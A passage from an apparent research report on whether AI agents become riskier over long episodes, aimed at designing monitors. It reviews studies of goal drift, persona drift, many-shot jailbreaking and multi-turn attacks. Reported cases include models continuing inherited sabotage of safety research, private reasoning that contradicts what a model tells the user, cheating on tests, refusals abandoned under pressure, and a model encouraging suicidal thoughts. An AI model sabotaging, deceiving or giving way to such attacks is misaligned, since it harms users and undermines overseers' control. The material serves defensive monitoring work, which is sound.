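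### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing. At each turn of a conversation, they compared the probabilities that a test model and GPT-4.1 assigned to possible next words. They measured the gap using KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. In one test, small models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made conflicting requests. In another, the test models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing.

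The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in the gap by the next turn = *a* + *b* × current gap.

If *b* is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and the gap should settle at −*a*/*b*, where the expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the gap should settle at 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal lowered this to 17.6, but for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, reminders raised it slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

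The negative slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because the same calculation would give a slope of about −1 if the gap varied at random around a fixed average, with nothing pulling it back. The slope for the 70B model without reminders was −1.05. For the 8B model with reminders it was −2.44, which, taken literally, would mean that each deviation from the settling point was 44% larger than the last and in the opposite direction. The results do show that drift doesn't always grow over eight to ten turns. But the models were small, none was doing an agent's work, and an agent can choose different words from GPT-4.1 while following every instruction.

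Much longer runs show a different pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection to how full the context was. A monitor that lowered its trust slightly at every step would be too suspicious of the good runs and too slow to react to the meltdowns.

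### What a monitor can infer

For the newer models, the number of steps completed is weak evidence of goal drift. Thirty steps of deliberate pressure had almost no effect on them in the trading test, and GPT-5.5 handled a long history well when the rule had been stated recently. Length matters more when an important rule is far back in the context and nobody has repeated it, or when the agent has been reading arguments against its instructions. A monitor can check for both. At step 150 of the billing job, it would do better to check when the agent last read the ban on touching the live database than to lower its trust by a fixed amount because 150 steps have passed. If the ban is far back or no longer in the context, the system can insert it again.

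Drift that has already begun is a much stronger warning. The takeover experiments suggest that many models will continue a bad run, or stop making it worse without repairing the damage. The monitor should then trust the agent much less, and should not restore that trust just because the next few actions look correct. Replacing the agent with a better model is not enough if the new one receives the same history. Asking the agent to state its goal is not a reliable check either. The answers matched the agents' conduct in Arike and colleagues' experiment, but several of the newer models named the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. The monitor should check the state of the work, including anything left over from earlier mistakes.

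The newest model in the trading experiments was GPT-5.1, and companies now deploy much more advanced ones. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in November, including on sessions where a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it and tell its team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%, on tasks that each model could solve alone. A model that failed may not have noticed the cheating, rather than having adopted a bad goal, but the bad work remains in either case.

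## Persona drift: does a model's character change with length?

An agent can keep pursuing the same goal while its manner changes. Developers usually train a model to have the character of a helpful, even-tempered assistant that declines harmful requests. Persona drift would matter to a monitor if the model's caution depended on that character, because an agent that no longer sounded like the assistant would then also be more likely to do something unacceptable.

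Early experiments suggested that drift comes quickly. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own standing instruction, such as to always reply in French. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, had drifted noticeably from their instructions, and the LLaMA model had begun to adopt its partner's. The team suspected that the models drifted because their attention to the instruction weakened as the conversation grew, but showed only that the drift and the weakening happened together.

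Characters assigned by a user still fade in newer models, but this can make the models behave more safely. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default manner, and did so more fully when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked about the character. Models in character at first answered harmful requests more often than the same models with no assigned character, but they refused more often as the characters faded. The billing agent has no assigned character to lose, so the relevant question for its monitor is whether the default character also fades.

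### The Assistant Axis

While a language model produces text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows how far a model is acting as its default assistant. It studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internals are open to researchers.

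The team had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. After discarding answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as itself. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles.

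The activations behind any later answer then have a position on this axis, which is high when the model is acting much as it does by default. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities, and Qwen sometimes invented a birthplace and years of work experience for itself.

To see whether models move along the axis by themselves, Lu and colleagues had more advanced models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed in their usual assistant range. They moved much further away when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss whether AI systems are self-aware.

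The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. If the effects of messages accumulated, the latest message should predict the movement better than the position. Some of the first figure may reflect differences between subjects, since a single message usually shows whether a conversation is about code or grief. Still, the result suggests that the user's latest message matters more than the length of the conversation.

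A model can also move back toward its assistant persona. In one conversation, an instruction to play a broker of inside information moved Qwen far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the normal range. At that point it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, whereas earlier it had consistently given unethical answers.

### Harmful answers and a proposed remedy

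Lu and colleagues next tested whether models far from the assistant end give more harmful answers. They opened 2,750 conversations, each with a different combination of role and harmless question, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between a model's position after the opening and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

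The researchers assigned these roles, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that drifts by itself becomes equally harmful, but the team's case studies show that it can. In a long exchange with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on the model's position. If *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length one and *τ* is the floor, then

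new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0),

where *h*·*v* is the current position. With a floor of 10, an activation at position 7 moves up to 10, while one at position 12 stays where it is. The researchers applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on a set of attacks that assign the model a role, without an overall loss on four tests of ability. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognised the danger and suggested seeking contact with other people.

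Without the cap, the attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a reduction of this size still leaves more than a quarter of them working. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, which a company renting an agent from its developer does not have. The coding results are good news for the billing agent, but 15 turns of chat differ greatly from 200 steps of tool use, and none of the three models was a frontier model or had reasoning training.

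### When both speakers are models

If a model's manner follows the latest message, it depends heavily on the other speaker, which in a team of agents may be another model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style, and compared where the debates ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because conversations repeatedly settle there.

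When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself, but one model often moved more than the other. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual regions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

The best-known attractor state comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of its conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Because these conversations change with length, they are the best support in this research for watching later turns more closely. But neither speaker had a job to finish, whereas two agents working on the billing program would keep receiving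 test results and error messages, which would probably return their attention to the task. A monitor might therefore watch for long stretches in which agents exchange messages without using a tool or hearing from a person.

### Asking a coding agent about itself

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the longest test of persona drift in coding agents. It used 57 real sessions, mostly software work, from 29 donors working with Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers copied each session's context at several points and asked each copy a question unrelated to the task, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements.

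A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. An answer that began by explaining that the model has no personal preferences could score 3. One that simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scored 0. To separate the effect of real work from that of length, the team asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns:

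drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the gap was 2.23 − 1.40 = 0.83.

Ding and colleagues gave 23 models from ten organisations the text of one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five questions about coding. One small model, Command R7B, moved slightly the other way. Claude wrote the transcript, so the results partly measure how readily the models copy another model's manner.

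The team then looked more closely at the first 1,500 steps with four Anthropic models. The table shows the drift gap at selected steps.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
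| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had changed by step 25 and changed little after that. The uncertainty on each figure is around 0.4 points, so the later changes are probably noise. In a 200-step episode, nearly all of these models' drift would occur in the first eighth.

In tests with Claude Sonnet 5, the same pattern held across the 57 sessions. The gap was already present at the first measurement, about a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. The main tests used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters from each session, so the late copies may not have read much more text than the early ones, which would weaken this evidence. But when the researchers repeated the test with the full text, the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way.

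Compaction made little difference either. Over 169 compactions, the gap fell by 0.03 on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change, so a monitor has no reason to assume that compaction resets an agent's manner.

The size of the shift is much less certain than its timing. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 according to the main judge, but scores from five judges from different developers ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so they differed even in direction. All five scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026 the team added newer models, and their gaps were 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so more capable models are evidently not all becoming steadier.

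### Why unrelated sessions produce the same shift

Ding and colleagues also gave the model a real session with its parts shuffled, and a real session from an unrelated project. Both changed the model's manner about as much as the original session did. The differences from the original were below 0.02 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result makes it hard to argue that the shift builds up between one user and one agent. If it came from growing familiarity or a frustrating series of failed tests, shuffling the session or replacing it with someone else's should have changed the effect. Almost any real working text seems to be enough to produce the shift.

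The shift therefore does little to distinguish a bad episode from a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's manner changes in 60% of runs that stay on task and 65% of runs that go off task. If a monitor initially puts the chance that a run is on task at 99%, seeing the change should lower that estimate only to about 98.9%.

### Reminders

Ding and colleagues restored the assistant manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange included a reminder that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences and one example of a very brief answer. With Sonnet 4.5, the effect showed no sign of fading over the next 20 turns. The table shows how Sonnet 5 scored after this and other insertions.

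| What the researchers inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange with the same structure | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, stated twice without the example | 2.99 |

Even an unrelated exchange about unit conversions helped, so part of the recovery comes from interrupting the session with something orderly. The scores are also high because the reminder tells the model that it has no preferences, and several of the questions then ask for its preferences. The model is following a recent instruction, which doesn't prove that anything deeper has returned to normal.

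Reminders had less effect in a harder test. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four AI judges rated the symptoms on a 54-point scale. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models fell out of character. The researchers compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only when the rating had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting level.

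| Type of reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| Repeating the full description of the persona | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had drifted | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than following the fixed schedule. Models typically received four or five of the simpler reminders when drift triggered them, compared with three on the schedule. A trigger can also act only after the model has drifted. The monitor's ratings were more useful for deciding what to correct than when. However, the 87% figure may be inflated, because the monitor wrote its instructions from the same list of symptoms that the judges used for scoring.

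Each reminder in this experiment also disappeared from the context after one reply, and ratings fell again between reminders. Ding and colleagues left their reminder in the context, which may be why its effect lasted longer. The students' conversations also contained little to remind the models of their role. Dongre and colleagues gave simulated customers a purchase or booking to complete, and a judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their role and goal held steady or improved slightly. An agent's task may provide the same kind of reminder.

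### Manner and misconduct

Measures of persona drift based on a model's activations don't always agree with those based on its answers. Ding and colleagues moved Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, then repeated their questions. The answers came no closer to the usual assistant manner, and their score fell by 0.24 points. This is a limited test, because Ding and colleagues adjusted only one layer, and Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers to work. Still, a monitor should not infer the model's internal state from a chatty answer, or the manner of its answers from its internal state.

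The change in manner had mixed practical effects. After reading the real session, the four Anthropic models were 18 to 53 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction to reply with a single command and nothing else. Opus 4.1's replies were typically about eight times as long as after filler, even though its manner had barely changed on the coding questions, so the score did not predict this fault well. When the models had to continue the session's work, the real context helped them choose the details of their next tool call, because it contained the file names and error messages they needed. It had almost no effect on their answers to simple factual questions.

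Neither team tested whether an agent whose manner has changed oversteps its permissions more often. The billing agent might say at step 150 that it finds the new database library beautiful and still respect the ban on touching live customer data. Conversely, some of the models that inherited goal drift named the right goal but left the wrong investments in place.

A monitor would learn more from a change of subject than from the step count. If an engineer starts discussing the agent's feelings halfway through the job, or the agent opens a file that tells it to play a character without rules, the monitor has a reason to examine the next actions more closely, whether at step 12 or step 150. The extra caution need not last for the rest of the episode, because Lu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary technical requests will return the model to its usual character. The monitor should still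 check anything the agent did in the meantime.

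## Many-shot jailbreaking: how earlier text changes later conduct

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context without further training, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a model given a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations will translate the next English word too (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). In-context learning helps a coding agent follow a project's naming style after reading a few files, but it may also lead an agent to copy its own bad habits, as Arike and colleagues suspected in their trading experiment.

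### The power law

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that a model became more likely to comply with a harmful request the more examples its context contained of an assistant complying with other harmful requests. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old.

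The effect followed a power law:

average of −log *P* = *C* / *n*ᵅ + *K*

*P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and *n* is the number of examples in the context. The left-hand side is large when that answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. *C* measures the model's initial resistance, and *α* measures how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added. If *K* is above zero, some resistance remains however many examples the context holds.

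Suppose *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is zero, and every harmful answer is equally likely. These numbers are invented. With four examples, the right-hand side is 8/√4 = 4, so the probability is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The table compares this model with one whose *C* is twice as large and another whose *α* is half as large.

| Examples in the context | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 16, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.25 |
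|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Doubling *C* makes the model much safer when there are few examples, but an attacker can then use 256 examples to get the effect that 64 had before. Halving *α* instead would raise that number to 4,096. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged, even when the training included instances of the attack. Larger models had a higher *α*, so they picked up the harmful pattern faster. The same kind of law described how models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that developers can't easily remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

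### Defences and newer models

Ackerman and Panickssery got better results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained it on attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitisation, which removes the markers that a model uses to recognise its own replies from a user's text. In one test, the original model replied appropriately only 3% to 4% of the time after 48 examples of an assistant insulting people. Sanitisation alone raised this to between 27% and 46%, and training alone to between 97% and 100%. The model could still learn harmless patterns from examples.

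Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that training made the power law much flatter. But a clear slope remained on one of their four sets of requests. They projected that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, which is about four times as much text as the model's context could hold. This is less reassuring for today's agents, which have far larger contexts.

Sanitisation also has no obvious equivalent for an agent's own history. The billing agent did take its earlier steps, so there are no false markers to remove. Training a model to behave well after a run of bad examples should carry over better to agents.

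Results on newer models are mixed. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that plain examples of harmful answers never worked on GPT-5.4, although the weakness was not fully fixed. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 examples failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could answer, so the test did not measure the model's own resistance. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) finds that harmful compliance still rises with the number and share of harmful examples, on models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. Developers seem to have stopped the plainest version of the attack without removing the underlying tendency to follow earlier examples. A filter that looks for long lists of harmful answers would probably not flag an agent that had skipped its tests a dozen times.

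### When an agent's own steps are the examples

By step 150, the billing agent's context may include more than a hundred of its own actions. If the agent cut corners in many of them, the context will unintentionally resemble a many-shot prompt.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the closest test of this on recent agents. Kirk, Souly and colleagues had four Claude models work as research agents inside a simulated AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. The team then had each model take over runs in which another model had already begun a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

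The models rarely noticed that they hadn't written the earlier steps, so the test probably also shows something about how they would treat their own record. But those steps included explicit reasoning about sabotage, which is much worse than an ordinary slip. The models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and may have behaved better because of it. A monitor has another reason to worry about Mythos Preview, because when the model continued sabotage from a history that contained such reasoning, its private reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

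Honest mistakes in earlier text can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. A model got credit for adding the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the recorded total was 40 when the true total was 37, and the next word was worth 5, then 45 counted as correct. A wrong total therefore didn't force the next answer to be wrong, but accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

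The comparison was always at turn 100, so length can't explain the difference. Length alone did have some effect on smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect with an error-free history but got worse when the researchers added errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also have helped that the models couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Many agents now reason in this way, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models that first showed it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited goal drift in the trading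 test even with reasoning switched on. Deciding whether to keep an investment is less clear-cut than doing a sum, which has one right answer that a model can work out again from scratch.

Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one run, an agent looking for a product kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a bad plan simply because it can't think of a better one.

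### Refusals that give way under pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied how models respond when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful request after being refused. A copy of each model played the user, and the requests concerned either specialised medical advice or weapons. An automated judge labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and the table shows the percentage labelled safe.

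| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The decline began around the third or fourth message after the opening request, which was about the models' second reply. Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points by its sixth reply and only 18 more over the next 45 replies. A monitor that lowered its trust by the same amount at every turn would have lowered it too slowly at the start.

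As the conversations went on, the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, yet the models' replies kept getting worse. This differs from persona drift, which depended mainly on the latest message. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely, but they don't claim that the accumulated context is the only cause. A mild follow-up question can still serve the original request, and a judge that reads the whole conversation may rate a late reply more harshly because of what came before it. Comparing conversations with and without an early concession would test their suggestion more directly.

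The study covers only three open models and two requests, and stronger models are more likely to keep refusing. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 later abandoned at most 10% of their initial refusals, compared with 47% to 60% for some weaker models.

### Length without bad examples

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of earlier text that contains no bad conduct to copy. They gave agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 still refused most harmful tasks.

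Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety here because the filler also made some agents worse at their work. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its willingness to attempt harmful ones was less dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half, and some of its new refusals may have been confusion rather than caution. Some agents also refused only after they had started using their tools, and for Grok 4 Fast the share of these late refusals grew with context length. A monitor that sees a refusal should still check what the agent did before it.

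*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that a long context can itself weaken a model's refusals. In several Llama and Qwen models, harmless or even meaningless filler weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did, and sometimes more. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions behaved as one would expect, complying with harmful requests after harmful examples but resisting them after harmless ones. The trained version resisted better after harmful examples but worse after harmless text. Training against one kind of context may therefore leave a model vulnerable in another.

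But most of these tests began with a malicious instruction, and the models were much more resistant when the instruction was benign. The filler seems to have made the models more likely to comply with someone else's harmful request, which is different from making them misbehave unprompted. On this evidence, 150 ordinary edits to the billing program would not by themselves lead the agent to the customer database, but they might make it less likely to refuse a hostile instruction at step 151. Because the effect varies so much between models, the company would do well to test its own agent with the same hostile instruction after a short harmless history and after a long one.

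### Do harmless steps reinforce good conduct?

If bad examples encourage bad conduct, good examples might discourage it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* partly supports this, since harmless examples counteracted harmful ones. But a context with a larger share of harmless examples may contain fewer harmful ones, which could also explain the result.

When Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals ahead of a many-shot attack, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, whereas a written warning cut it to 2%. They also trained a model to respond harmlessly to the attack, after which further harmless examples did not make harmless answers more likely. The model may already have been about as well behaved as examples could make it. Sinha and colleagues' results look similar, since the largest models started out near-perfect and an error-free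 history kept them there. In Kim and colleagues' tests, harmless examples sometimes made matters worse.

These experiments used questions, answers and sums, and an agent's own harmless tool calls might have a different effect. For now, a monitor shouldn't assume that a long run of good steps keeps an agent reliable, though it can still be evidence that the agent was reliable to begin with.

### After the first fault

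A fault matters more than a harmless step because it may reveal a problem with the agent and also leaves a bad example in the context. One example is unlikely to change much, given that five had no visible effect on Claude 2.0. But a small increase in risk per step adds up over a long job. Suppose the billing agent commits a fault at step 50, and its risk of an unacceptable action rises from 0.1% to 1% per step. The chance of at least one more unacceptable action in the remaining 150 steps then rises from 14% to 78%.

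The monitor's response should depend on whether the agent's faults are all of one kind. In Anil and colleagues' tests, harmful examples on one topic didn't make the model comply with requests on another, but examples on many topics did. If the billing agent has skipped its tests three times, the monitor should mainly expect it to skip them again. If the agent has skipped a test, edited a file outside the project and sent a log to an outside service, the monitor has reason to suspect everything the agent does.

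The company can also remove the bad example from the agent's context. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by letting the model see only its most recent turns. Their task was to keep a running total, which requires only the previous answer, but the billing agent may need to know about its fault to repair it. A short factual note about what went wrong, with a warning not to repeat it, would probably be safer than the full record of the faulty steps. The monitor should still keep the full record, because the fault remains evidence about the agent even after it is removed from the agent's context.

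## Are later steps riskier than earlier ones?

When a monitor has detected nothing wrong by step 149, the relevant figure is the probability that the next action will be the episode's first fault. Published studies rarely report it. Suppose a company runs the billing job 1,000 times. By the end of step 149, 100 runs have gone wrong and 900 are clean. At step 150, one of the 900 clean runs has its first fault, and ten of the 100 faulty runs have another.

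| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at step 150 among clean runs | 1 / 900 | 0.11% |
| Average fault rate at step 150 across all runs | 11 / 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Cumulative failure by step 150 | 101 / 1,000 | 10.1% |

A monitor watching a run in which nothing has gone wrong so far should use the 0.11% rate. The average across all runs is ten times as high because it includes runs that have already gone wrong, and it tends to rise over time as more of them do. The share of runs that have failed can never fall, since a failed run stays failed.

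In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 evaluations of agent safety. None reported all the information needed to calculate the risk at each attempt. Most gave a single cumulative rate at a fixed limit, which can't show whether risk rose or fell along the way.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* is an exception. In each of its 84,540 runs, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and had taken it by the end in 17.6%, an average risk of about 0.7% for each later step. GPT-4o mini's risk stayed nearly flat, DeepSeek 3.1 took the small reward mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B's risk had a second peak late in the run. The instructions caused some of the early failures, since agents told to play a child took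 the small reward far more often than those told to play an adult. Taking a reward early is also very different from misconduct.

### Attacks that last many turns

In *BLINDSPOT*, a simulated user tries to get an agent to break a policy, for example by sending a confidential report outside the company. If the agent refuses, the user changes its approach. The benchmark combines 22 kinds of attack with 35 scenarios, and its conversations average 14.7 turns. A turn is one message from the user and the agent's response, which may include tool calls.

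The paper looks at when 16 runs that ended in an unsafe action failed. None failed in the first four turns. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13 and all 16 by turn 19.

This apparent rise in risk comes from a sample that leaves out every run that stayed safe. When every run in a sample eventually fails, the risk among runs that have not yet failed has to reach 100%. If another 784 runs had stayed safe through turn 19, that risk would be about 0.4% at turn 5, 0.1% per turn from turn 6 to turn 11, 0.3% at turns 12 and 13, and 0.06% per turn after that.

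The design of the attacks also partly explains the four quiet turns at the start, because an agent is unlikely to break a rule before anyone has given it a reason to. Fourteen of the 22 attacks proceed in stages, and only three consist of a single attempt. In one attack, the simulated user begins with legitimate requests, then adds pressure, and only later asks for the forbidden action.

Another *BLINDSPOT* experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers ran the same set-ups with limits of one, four and eight turns, and at full length. Dividing the additional failures by the number of runs that had not yet failed gives a rough risk per turn. The table's last column assumes that full-length runs have 15 turns.

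| Model | Turn 1 | Turns 2–4 | Turns 5–8 | Turn 9 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

For these models, risk was highest at the first turn and fell after that, perhaps partly because the riskiest set-ups failed early and dropped out. Mistral Large 3 had already failed in 35% of runs with a four-turn limit, so the 16 runs with four safe turns don't represent the whole benchmark. The decline may also be exaggerated, because the simulated user knows the turn limit and may press harder when time is short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model, failed too rarely to show a trend. Its unsafe rate was 0% with one turn, 1% with four or eight, and 2% at full length.

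A persistent attacker can still make later turns more dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of runs when the simulated user could see its responses, and in 1% when the user could not. For GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 11%. Some agents also refused at first and gave in later. If someone keeps asking a billing agent for customer data, the monitor should treat each request as a new risk, even if the agent has already refused several.

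*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also put agents under pressure from a simulated user. It ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns, then again with a limit of ten. The unsafe rate rose most in a category called long-horizon instability, in which agents become unreliable over many steps, often by skipping checks after small errors have built up. The rate there rose from 22 of 35 runs (62.9%) to 28 of 35 (80.0%).

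Some increase would be expected even if every turn were equally risky. With four turns, 37.1% of runs in this category stayed safe. If the risk per turn were constant, the unsafe rate after ten turns would be

1 − 0.371^(10/4) ≈ 92%.

The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Scenarios | Unsafe, up to 4 turns | Unsafe, up to 10 turns | Expected for 10 turns at constant risk |
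|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability (35) | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift (35) | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| The other 14 categories (110) | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |
| All (180) | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% |

The actual rate was below the constant-risk figure in every row, so these results are no evidence that risk increases from turn to turn. Taken at face value, they suggest that the risk per turn fell from about 22% to about 10% in the instability category. However, episodes could end before the limit, and a short episode has fewer chances to go wrong. A constant risk would fit the 80% if the longer episodes lasted only about six and a half turns, and a rising risk would fit if they were even shorter.

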